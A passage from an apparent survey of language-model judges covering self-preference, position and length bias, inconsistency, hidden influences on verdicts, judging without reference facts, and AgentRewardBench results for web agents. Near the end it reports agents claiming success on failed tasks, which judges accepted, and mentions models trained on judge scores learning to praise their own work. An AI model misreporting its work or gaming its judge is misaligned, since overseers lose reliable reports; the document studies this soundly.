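| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

When Awuni and colleagues compared judges on the same answers, Yi and Qwen had the same bias. Looking at one judge at a time hides this. The Yi judge looks unbiased because it gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the other families' answers about 50%, but the other judges rated Yi's answers considerably lower than that. The Qwen judge looks strongly biased when its support for Qwen's answers is compared with its support for the others, but much of that gap exists because Qwen's answers were the best.

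Familiarity seems to explain much of this preference. On average, judges gave each token about twice the probability when the answer came from their own family. When Awuni and colleagues added this to their statistical model, the effect of belonging to the same family shrank by 61%. This supports Wataoka and colleagues' idea for prompted judges, but it is a correlation, and familiar answers may have other features that judges favour.

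Not every careful test finds the bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted the human scores and the average effect of judges from other model families, and found no family preference for any of three models. But Koyama and colleagues found self-preference in all 12 models they tested on image captions, even when the judges were given human-written captions for comparison. The bias appears to vary with the models and the task, so a figure from one experiment is a poor guide to another.

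The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family. Koyama and colleagues combined the scores of several judges, which reduced the bias without lowering agreement with human ratings. Combining judges works best when their biases point in different directions, because these partly cancel out.

### When the judge and the agent share a model

Developers often use the same model, or a close relative, as both agent and judge. A judge with self-preference would then accept this agent's failed runs more often than equally well-disguised failures by other agents. Familiar wording could contribute, though probably less than in chat, since much of a trajectory is tool results and screenshots that the agent did not write. The judge might also accept the agent's plan more readily because it would have made the same one.

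The most direct test is in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). They collected 931 runs by four agents that operate phone apps, and people labelled each run a success or a failure. Five models served as judges, each using six methods. Two of the judges, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, each came from the same model family as one of the agents.

With the simplest method, the GPT-5-mini judge accepted 37.5% of the GPT-5-mini agent's failures but only 10.7% of the other agents' failures. Part of this gap exists because that agent's failures were harder to spot. The other four judge models also accepted them about 16 points more often than other agents' failures. That leaves an excess of 11 points that may be favouritism, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 21. The agent had only 56 failed runs, so 11 points amounts to about six runs.

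Across all six methods, the excess for GPT-5-mini was 2.1 points, which is compatible with no bias. The Qwen judge was 8.8 points harsher on its own family's failures than the other judges' results would predict. The simplest method gave the judge the agent's actions and screenshots but not its reasoning, so the input contained little of the agent's own prose that could be familiar to the judge. These results do not rule out self-preference in judges that rely on an agent's written report.

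In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen families look for errors in individual steps taken by customer-service and coding agents. They found no significant self-preference, but they compared how often judges flagged each agent without adjusting for how many errors it made. A judge that is lenient towards agents from its own model family may still flag them more often if they make more errors.

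Their human labels allow a somewhat better comparison. On the customer-service tasks, when GPT-OSS-120B was set to reason at length, people rejected 24% of its flags against the Qwen agent but only 11% of its flags against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family. For the Qwen judge, they rejected 11% of flags against the Qwen agent and 10% of those against GPT-OSS-20B. This might indicate that GPT-OSS-120B was too strict with the Qwen agent, but when it reasoned less, its shares were nearly equal, at 44% and 41%, so the evidence is weak.

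*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found stronger signs of self-preference in a test of 25 versions of customer-service agents from six providers, where judges scored the quality of service on a seven-point scale. Claude Opus 4.8 generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the gap was 0.75 points wider for Claude agents than for others. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to self-preference by the Claude judge. But comparing two judges cannot show which one is biased, and GPT-5.5 may have scored Claude agents too low.

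Opus still ranked the agents in nearly the same order as their actual success rates (rho 0.94). A bias of this size therefore matters less for ranking very different agents than for applying a fixed pass mark, which a Claude agent could reach only because Opus overrated it. A judge can also favour its own model without ranking it first. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored how well seven models, including itself, handled customer complaints, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out slightly ahead of GPT-5. An unbiased judge might have given DeepSeek a larger lead, so the result does not rule out self-preference.

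### Mistakes that models share

A judge can have no preference for its own model and still approve the same mistakes. For a factual report, this may be a more serious problem than self-preference, and choosing a judge from another company does not necessarily solve it. On the knowledge questions above that Qwen2.5-72B had got wrong itself, it gave other models' wrong answers a probability of about 43% when the right answer was next to them.

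Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar pattern among judges of agents. Of 87 pairs of agents whose success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, the best judge ranked the less successful agent first in 27 (31%). Averaging the scores of four judges, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, gave the same number of errors, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. Some of these may not be the judges' errors. The success rates came from a limited set of tasks, so when two agents are almost equal, the one with the higher rate may just have been lucky. Either way, agreement among the four judges was not independent confirmation. Refusing to rank pairs whose scores were too close halved the error rate on the remaining pairs to 14.8%.

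The phone-agent study shows that the choice of judge model can still affect the kinds of errors a judge makes. For each model, Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of 48 such errors were successful runs that the model rejected. With Qwen, 71 of 78 were failed runs that it accepted. Changing the instructions or the choice of screenshots had not removed these errors.

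One task was to find the nearest parking lot. The agent searched the map and opened a result without checking that it was the nearest, and the judges accepted the run without checking the distances either. The agent and the judges all overlooked the word "nearest" in the instructions. Judges can make this mistake without favouring any model, and a judge from another model family will catch it only if it compares the distances.

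## MT-Bench: agreement with people, answer order and length

The usual defence of language-model judges is that they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the source of both this defence and some of the best-known evidence against such judges.

### Agreement with people

MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions for chatbots, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and maths (where GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve). Each question has a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared pairs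 of answers and picked the better one or declared a tie. These are the rates of agreement on the first questions, and those on the follow-ups were nearly the same:

| | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Two random judges | 50% | 33% |

People usually quote the first column, but it covers only 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie when its verdict changed, so the 85% leaves out those cases.

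The table also does not show that GPT-4 is a better judge than a person. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with individual people 90% of the time without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 came fairly close to the first figure but was 15 percentage points below the second.

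Some of the disagreements may have been the people's mistakes. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the person GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. However, a persuasive but wrong explanation could also lead people to respond this way.

Newer models have hardly improved on the 85%. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges released between 2024 and 2026 on MT-Bench. With ties excluded, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, did no better than GPT-4 had in 2023. On 350 other pairs, where the labels recorded which answer was correct, the same judges agreed with the labels 65% to 96% of the time. Differences in people's tastes probably limit agreement on MT-Bench.

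Norman and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench, despite 85% agreement, and attribute the gap to chance agreement. Chance cannot explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement on three equally common outcomes gives a kappa of 0.77. The 85% excludes ties, but the kappa apparently includes them. If so, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement, almost the same as GPT-4's 66%.

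Agreement also varies a lot between tasks. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) combined 20 datasets into JUDGE-BENCH and had 11 models grade its more than 70,000 items, which people had already graded. GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.28 on items people had sorted into categories, and its average rho was 0.50 on items they had scored. But its kappa was 0.84 for choosing which answer followed an instruction, and 0.72 on QAGS, the set of summaries with unsupported statements, where individual people reached 0.74. Its kappa was about zero or negative for the safety of medical answers and conversations, partly because models often refused to give a grade and the researchers replaced the missing grades with random ones.

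The models in JUDGE-BENCH agreed more with non-experts than with experts, and more with people's grades of human writing than with their grades of machine-generated text. These comparisons involve different datasets, so the tasks may explain part of the differences. Still, high agreement between a judge and ordinary chatbot users is weak evidence that the judge can assess specialised work.

### Average preferences and single verdicts

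In the MT-Bench comparisons without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were close in quality and nearly 100% of the time when they were far apart. GPT-4 could therefore rank the six models much as people did, but it was less reliable when comparing individual answers from similar models.

Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 700 of 1,000 questions, and a judge disagrees with them on a random 15% of the questions. The judge picks A about 640 times (595 of the 700, plus 45 of the other 300). A still wins easily, so the 150 wrong verdicts don't matter much to someone choosing between the two models, but they do matter to someone who has to act on a single verdict.

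The same gap appears when questions have a right answer. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) had 11 language models and two simple text-matching programs mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, using reference answers. On this task, people agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time on average, or 0.96 on Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. The best language models reached only about 0.88, and the scores they gave the nine models were up to five points off.

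One of the two programs only checked whether a reference answer appeared in the text. Its pi was 0.64, yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did (rho 0.99). A judge can therefore rank models well and still be too unreliable to grade individual answers.

GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were not specific enough, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward" instead of "Edward VI". Thakur and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how often judges pass answers they cannot properly assess. The estimates were 69% for GPT-4 Turbo and 90% for Llama-3 70B. By a simple count, however, the best judges wrongly rejected more answers than they wrongly accepted, which is possible if most of the answers were right.

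### The order of the answers

To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 first-turn questions twice, producing pairs of very similar answers. Three judges compared each pair, then compared it again with the answers swapped. The judges' prompt included an instruction to ignore the order and allowed ties.

| Judge | Consistent verdict | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Unusable output |
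|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |

In another example, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred the first because it was "more detailed". When the researchers swapped the answers, it preferred the other one for the same reason.

The test is deliberately hard, since even people may be unable to tell such answers apart. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent 98.8% of the time. Renaming the assistants raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56.2%, so part of its bias was for the name "Assistant A".

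The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judgments and turns many close comparisons into ties, including 35% of GPT-4's in this test. Choosing the order at random requires only one judgment per pair and cancels out the bias over many comparisons, but any single verdict may still depend on the order. Even a consistent verdict can be wrong, since a judge may prefer the worse answer in both positions.

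The best recent judges have much less position bias on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 picked the first answer almost exactly half the time over both orders, while Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Among 16 judges, the median share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder pairs with known right answers. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 13% to 38%, but Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on the harder pairs. The researchers had switched off several judges' built-in reasoning, which may have affected these figures.

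Close comparisons remain difficult for some models. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and on up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

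The direction of the bias depended on the prompt's layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek picked the summary shown first in both orders on 52% of pairs and the one shown second on 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured whichever summary was next to the article.

Differences in layout might explain why other results conflict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, the same model picked the second summary in both orders 273 times and the first 27 times. A developer therefore has to measure the bias with the prompt the judge will use.

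Zarei and colleagues also tested a more elaborate remedy, in which the judge could declare two summaries equal and had to write an analysis before comparing them on each criterion, such as coherence. Together, the two changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%, although allowing ties alone often increased it. With both changes, the same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of cases, mostly because the judges now called the summaries equal. Those ties may well have been correct, but nobody compared them with human judgments.

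### Length

To test the effect of length, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new version before the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item one. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 did so in two (8.7%). The test was small and covered one rather obvious kind of padding.

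Later results on length differ. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But in Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, even though winners and losers differed by only 13 or 14 words on average. After the models rewrote their summaries to about a tenth of the article's length, the average difference shrank to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

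Length did not necessarily cause most of the original preference. A few extra words in a short summary can add a fact, and the rewriting may have changed the content as well as the length. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which is unrelated to Thakur and colleagues' paper, separates length from content better. The researchers added elaboration but no new facts to 50 answers. Three judges favoured the expanded versions, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. The same judges chose a complete answer over a truncated one 88% to 100% of the time, so they could evidently detect missing content.

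### Different verdicts on the same input

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) had three open models repeat the same judgments three times with identical settings. On MT-Bench, Qwen3-32B was the most consistent of the three, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

The simplest task was closer to judging a single report. The judge read an article and one summary, and decided whether the summary was factually consistent with the article. Agreement among the three runs, measured by alpha, was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

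Language models normally pick each word partly at random, and an obvious solution is to switch this off. Haldar and Hockenmaier advise against it because accuracy fell, but the drop was only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the usual variation between runs. A better objection is that it may not work for commercial models. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge the same answers to 500 prompts twice at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove this randomness. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts.

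This also happens when a judge marks answers one at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a check in which a language model marked the same 82 items against a rubric twice and gave the same mark both times on 71 of them (87%).

Asking a judge for repeated verdicts and taking the majority helps only if the judge is usually right. If a judge wrongly passes a failed run 30% of the time, a majority of three independent verdicts is wrong 21.6% of the time. If it wrongly passes a more deceptive run 70% of the time, the majority is wrong 78.4% of the time. Consistent verdicts are therefore not evidence of accuracy. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, but its reliability over repeated runs was 0.992 out of 1.

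Changing the judge can expose errors that rerunning the same judge does not. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examined 15 pairs of models for which the researchers expected a particular winner. The expected result held in every rerun of the main judge for 12 pairs, but it held for every judge in only eight.

### Influences that the judge does not mention

Many judges explain their verdicts, so a developer might hope to detect bias by reading the explanations. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested whether this works by adding invented labels to texts. Six judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. A line after each pair could state, for example, that one text dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. The researchers then swapped only the labels and measured how much more often a judge chose the first text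 when it had the more favourable label.

| Judge and label | Texts | Shift towards the label (points) | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, "2025" over "1950" | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, "2025" over "1950" | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, "human" over "language model" | Stories | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, "educated" over "uneducated" | Stories | 74 | 13% |

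These are some of the larger effects. GPT-4o's preference for a "human" label was only 6 points on factual answers, and labels for the author's gender had little effect on any judge. Some influence from dates is reasonable for factual answers, since one from 1950 may be out of date, but the date is a poor reason to prefer one story over another. In either case, an honest explanation would mention the date.

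Explanations mentioned the education label more often for factual questions than for stories (76% compared with 13% for Qwen3-235B). But the label could affect the judge's decision whether or not the explanation mentioned it. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the judge decided for the stated reasons.

### Which faults remain when the judge sees one run

Bias towards the first or second answer cannot arise when a judge passes or fails a single agent's trajectory, because there is no second answer. It can arise when a developer asks the judge to choose the best of several runs. Even with a single trajectory, the order of material within the prompt might matter. When Thakur and colleagues rearranged the reference answers, smaller judges' verdicts on individual trivia answers often changed, while larger judges' verdicts were mostly stable.

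An agent can still affect the verdict through length and tone, by padding its report, repeating its claims or sounding more certain than its evidence allows. All the length tests above compared two texts, so they do not show how often padding turns a fail into a pass. Marioriyad and colleagues also compared pairs, and they tested labels, not tone. There is more direct evidence from training on judges' scores for single answers, where some models learned to praise their own work.

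Variation between runs clearly remains, since judges' verdicts on single summaries and rubric items changed from one run to another. This variation matters more here than in a ranking, because there may be only one verdict on whether a refund went through, and no others to average out an error. The tendency to pass doubtful answers can also remain.

The judge's errors are also harder to find when it grades a single trajectory. When it compares two answers, a developer can swap their order, and if the judge then prefers the other answer, at least one verdict is wrong. A pass/fail verdict can't be tested this way. Repeating it reveals only errors that vary between runs, so a judge that accepts the same false report every time will seem reliable until someone checks what the agent did.

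## Judging answers without knowing the facts

A judge that is consistent, unbiased and unaffected by answer length can still be wrong because it does not know the right answer. In *Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate* (2023), Yongkang Liu and colleagues tested this with conversational replies, many of them fluent but false.

### False replies in conversation

The researchers built two test sets. KdConv-ADV contains 182 examples from Chinese conversations. Half are open-ended, such as "What do you think of Tokyo?", and half have one right answer, such as a place or a date. For each factual question, GPT-4 wrote five replies, and the researchers changed the key information to make it false or irrelevant. They kept the three replies that shared the fewest words with the real reply. They deliberately gave the judges no facts to check the replies against.

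In one conversation, somebody asks where in Japan the film director Hayao Miyazaki comes from. ChatGPT scored the replies from 0 to 1 for consistency, which the researchers defined to include agreement with outside facts. It gave the correct reply, Tokyo, 0.9 and the three false replies 1.0 each. One false reply was "He is from Taipei, Taiwan", and another named a place that does not exist.

The other set, DSTC7-ADV, has 342 questions about short video clips, such as how many people are in the room. For this set, the judges did get the facts, in a written description of the clip. The researchers made false replies by reversing the meaning of true ones. For example, "only a single man" became "not only a single man", so the false replies looked almost the same as the true ones.

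Three people also rated the replies. These are the rank correlations (rho) with their ratings, averaged over coherence, relevance, consistency and fluency:

| | ChatGPT | BLEU-4 (word overlap with the real reply) |
|---|---|---|
| KdConv-ADV, factual questions, no facts supplied | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| DSTC7-ADV, description supplied | 0.37 | 0.07 |

Without the facts, ChatGPT's scores were unrelated to people's, and three open models did no better. BLEU did well on the same questions mostly because of how the test was built. The researchers had picked false replies that overlapped little with the real reply. The real reply was apparently also one of the replies being scored, so it matched itself perfectly.

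The comparison suggests that supplying the facts helps, but it is not a controlled test. The two sets differ in language, questions and how the researchers made the false replies, and nobody gave the judges the missing facts for KdConv-ADV.

Supplying the facts was also not enough. Even with the description in the prompt, ChatGPT often gave false replies 0.9 for consistency. For one clip that showed a single person, it gave the true replies 1.0 and a reply that counted seven people 0.9. A rank correlation measures only the order of the scores, which is right here, but a developer who set the pass mark at 0.8 would have passed the false reply too.

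### Wrong answers to maths problems

A maths problem is different because the judge can work out the answer itself. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions from MT-Bench, each with answers by two much weaker models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 compared each pair in both orders, which made 20 judgments. The researchers counted a judgment as a failure when GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

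| What GPT-4 had to do | Failures |
|---|---|
| Compare the two answers | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem step by step, then compare | 6 of 20 |
| Compare the two answers with a reference answer | 3 of 20 |

GPT-4 had written the reference answer itself earlier, without seeing the other two answers. The drop from 14 failures to 3 therefore required no outside knowledge.

In another of their examples, someone buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. GPT-4 got this right when given only the question. When asked to judge two answers, $115 and $295, it worked out the three subtotals correctly but then wrote that $100 + $90 + $90 = $295 and declared the second answer accurate.

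Having the judge solve the problem first helps less than giving it a separate reference answer, because the answers being judged are still in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 often repeated the mistakes in those answers when it was supposed to be working independently. But they tested only ten questions, so the difference between six failures when the judge solved the problem first and three when it had a reference could easily be chance.

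### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge's own answer is a useful reference only if it is right. In 2025, researchers checked the GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplies as references for its 40 maths and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. They corrected these by hand and added BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions. Financial analysts wrote the questions and reference answers, taking about an hour per question.

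Six language models answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each answer as correct or incorrect with the help of the reference, and the researchers dropped the cases on which they reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges. Because each judge had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate those it had got right from those it had got wrong. The table shows each judge's agreement with people (kappa) when it marked one answer at a time:

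| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, own answer as reference | Could not answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
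| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

When a judge could not answer a question and had no reference answer, its agreement with people was close to chance. Giving it its own wrong answer as a reference made no clear difference, since these figures have margins of error of up to 0.15. A human-written reference raised agreement to between 0.56 and 0.81.

GPT-4o's kappa of 0.81 doesn't mean that it judged best on the questions it couldn't answer. Models probably get more answers right on the questions GPT-4o could answer, which makes agreement by chance more likely and so lowers kappa for the same rate of agreement. Comparing different references on the same questions is safer.

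The average over all questions hides much of this problem. GPT-4o's overall kappa without a reference was 0.47, which looks mediocre but usable, yet its verdicts were nearly worthless on the questions it had got wrong. With human references, the small Qwen model reached 0.63, higher than the much larger GPT-4o scored without them.

The reference's correctness mattered more than who wrote it. GPT-4o answers that people had verified as correct worked nearly as well as human-written references. When the researchers introduced errors into the human-written references, the judges rejected many correct answers. References taken from unrelated questions did not have this effect, so the judges were evidently using the reference's content.

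Occasionally GPT-4o overruled a wrong reference. One reference had swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts, two American ways of saving for retirement. GPT-4o pointed out the error and accepted the correct answer. It could do this only because it had already learned the difference between the two.

### Does the gap close with stronger judges?

The judges in that experiment date from 2024, and newer models can probably answer many of the questions. This should improve their average accuracy even if they remain just as bad at judging questions they cannot answer. If a judge can answer a share s of the questions, its overall accuracy is

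> accuracy = s · a + (1 − s) · b

where a is its accuracy on questions it can answer and b its accuracy on the others. Suppose a is 95% and b is 60%. A judge that can answer 70% of the questions is right 84.5% of the time, and one that can answer 95% of them is right about 93% of the time. The gap between a and b has not closed, but it affects fewer verdicts.

This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that stronger models were better judges overall but no better at recognising their own remaining mistakes.

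Recent judges seem to depend less on reference answers in subjects they know well. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models can help teach a second language, compared several judges and three prompts with human marks on 48 tasks. The best combination was DeepSeek V3.2 with a reference answer, which agreed with people 91.1% of the time (kappa 0.746). Overall, though, adding a reference to the plain prompt improved results only slightly or not at all. The third prompt, which supplied a reference and also asked for step-by-step reasoning, gave the worst results.

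Specialised subjects are harder for language models to judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears appeals over public contracts. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Human examiners and another language model both graded the models' work, and their marks differed substantially. Legal grading involves judgement as well as knowledge, so ignorance of the law may not explain the whole difference.

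Judging also gets harder as the models under evaluation improve. Developers can debias a judge by using a small set of human labels to estimate its errors and correct its average verdict. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, using it can at most halve the number of human labels needed for an accurate estimate, even with debiasing. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller still. Developers evaluating the newest and strongest model will often face this limit, because no better judge exists.

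The gap narrows on any fixed set of questions as judges learn to answer them, and it reappears when developers move on to harder ones.

### Facts that a judge has to be shown

A judge that cannot tell whether an answer is true still has to return a verdict. The experiments suggest that it then relies on what it can assess, such as whether the answer is fluent, addresses the question and resembles a right answer. "He is from Taipei, Taiwan" passes all three tests. Plausibility is often a reasonable guide, since most plausible answers may well be true, but it fails on plausible false answers, which are the errors a judge is most needed to catch.

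Using a stronger model as the judge helps with answers about mathematics and general knowledge, but often doesn't help with an agent's report of its actions. Suppose an agent reports that it entered a particular refund in a particular database this morning. The judge's training can't have covered this event, because it happened afterward and the record is private. The judge also can't infer from its other knowledge whether the refund went through.

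| Question | Can a better model answer it unaided? | What the judge needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| What do the ten books cost? | Yes, by calculation | Nothing beyond the question |
| Where was Miyazaki born? | Yes, if it learned this in training | Nothing, or a reference work |
| How many people are in the clip? | No | The clip or an accurate description |
| Did the agent refund $60 for the lamp? | No | The payment record |

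Suppose 100 customers each receive the message "I have refunded your $60", and the refund went through in 80 cases. A judge given only the message has the same input every time. If it accepts all the messages, it is right 80% of the time but catches none of the 20 false ones. If it flags a random quarter of them, it catches, on average, 5 false messages and wrongly flags 20 true ones. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, however capable the model is.

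Real reports differ in their wording, and a judge may find clues in them, such as a missing confirmation number or a contradiction. Better models may be better at spotting these clues. But the clues come only from the text, and an agent may mistakenly report a refund in exactly the words it would have used if it had issued one.

A judge can mark a maths answer by comparing it with a reference answer, because the answer is all the judge has to assess. A reference isn't enough to check an agent's report, because it describes only what should have happened. If the reference is "refund $60 for the lamp" and the agent reports that it refunded $60 for the lamp, the report matches the reference even if no refund was made. To detect a false report, the judge also needs evidence of what actually happened.

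*FrontierFinance* (2026), a test in which agents build financial models, gives its judge both kinds of information. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, can receive an expert-written rubric of what good work should contain. It also has one tool for searching company reports filed with the US securities regulator and another for reading Excel files. It might have seen an old company report in training, but it can't have seen a spreadsheet the agent has just made.

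Once the judge has the relevant record, its task may be easier than marking a hard maths answer, because it can check that a payment log contains no refund without deriving anything. Even small judges improved greatly when they were given the right answer. But the judge still has to read the record carefully, and ChatGPT often failed to do this with the video descriptions.

The record also has to be independent of the claim. The altered references show that false information can mislead a judge that has been told to trust it. If the log contains only the agent's own note that the refund is complete, it just repeats the agent's report.

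## AgentRewardBench: judging recorded runs of web agents

A judge of a web agent can look at the pages the agent visited as well as the text it wrote. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of how well judges use this evidence. It covers 1,302 recorded runs of agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL.

The 351 tasks came from five benchmarks. WebArena uses copies of ordinary sites such as a shop and a forum, and VisualWebArena adds tasks that depend on images. In AssistantBench, agents search the open web for information. WorkArena and the harder WorkArena++ use ServiceNow, a platform for office work.

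Six experts, all web agent researchers, reviewed the runs' screenshots, actions and written reasoning. For each run, they recorded whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects (such as buying extra products), and whether it repeated actions without making progress. A second expert labelled some of the runs again, and the two agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded.

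### What the judges saw

None of the judges received every screenshot. The AER judge received the agent's reasoning and actions, plus the final page as either a screenshot or another model's description of it. The NNetNav judge received a summary of how the pages had changed, rated each run from 1 to 5 and passed runs rated 4 or higher. Lù and colleagues also built a simpler judge, which received all the actions and reasoning, plus the final page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page).

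In this table, a positive is a successful run. The last column is calculated from the other two and the number of runs that experts judged successful, about 27% of the 1,106 test runs.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AER, GPT-4o with screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 12% |
| NNetNav, Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% | 27% |
| Simple judge, GPT-4o with page text | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% |
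| Simple judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with page text | 68.8% | 81.6% | 13% |
| Simple judge, Qwen2.5-VL with page text | 64.3% | 89.8% | 18% |
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 4% |

A precision of 70% means that 30% of the runs a judge accepts as successful are failures. The paper describes it as judges wrongly marking 30% of runs as successful, which is true only of the accepted runs. The GPT-4o judge in the third row accepted about 351 runs, of which about 106 were failures. Those 106 are 30% of the accepted runs, but 13% of all failures and 10% of all runs.

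Precision also varied between benchmarks. The same judge had a precision of 95% on WorkArena and 63% on VisualWebArena, partly because agents succeeded twice as often on WorkArena.

The judges were much worse at spotting side effects. GPT-4o flagged 92% of the runs that had them, but only 7.7% of the runs it flagged actually did. About 6.5% of all runs had side effects, so a flagged run was only slightly more likely to have them than a run picked at random.

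Showing GPT-4o mini the final page improved its precision as a judge only slightly. Precision was 60.7% when it saw only the agent's actions and reasoning, 64.5% when it also saw a screenshot, 61.5% with the page text and 62.1% with both. Recall rose more, from 73.9% to between 78% and 86%. The judge apparently based most of its verdicts on what the agent did and wrote.

### Where the judges went wrong

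Lù and colleagues read the GPT-4o judge's explanations to find out why it accepted failed runs. In one task, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had the right one. The judge repeated this claim, although the page layout showed it was false. In another run, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this claim too. Such claims are a major cause of false positives, and later tests measure how often agents make them.

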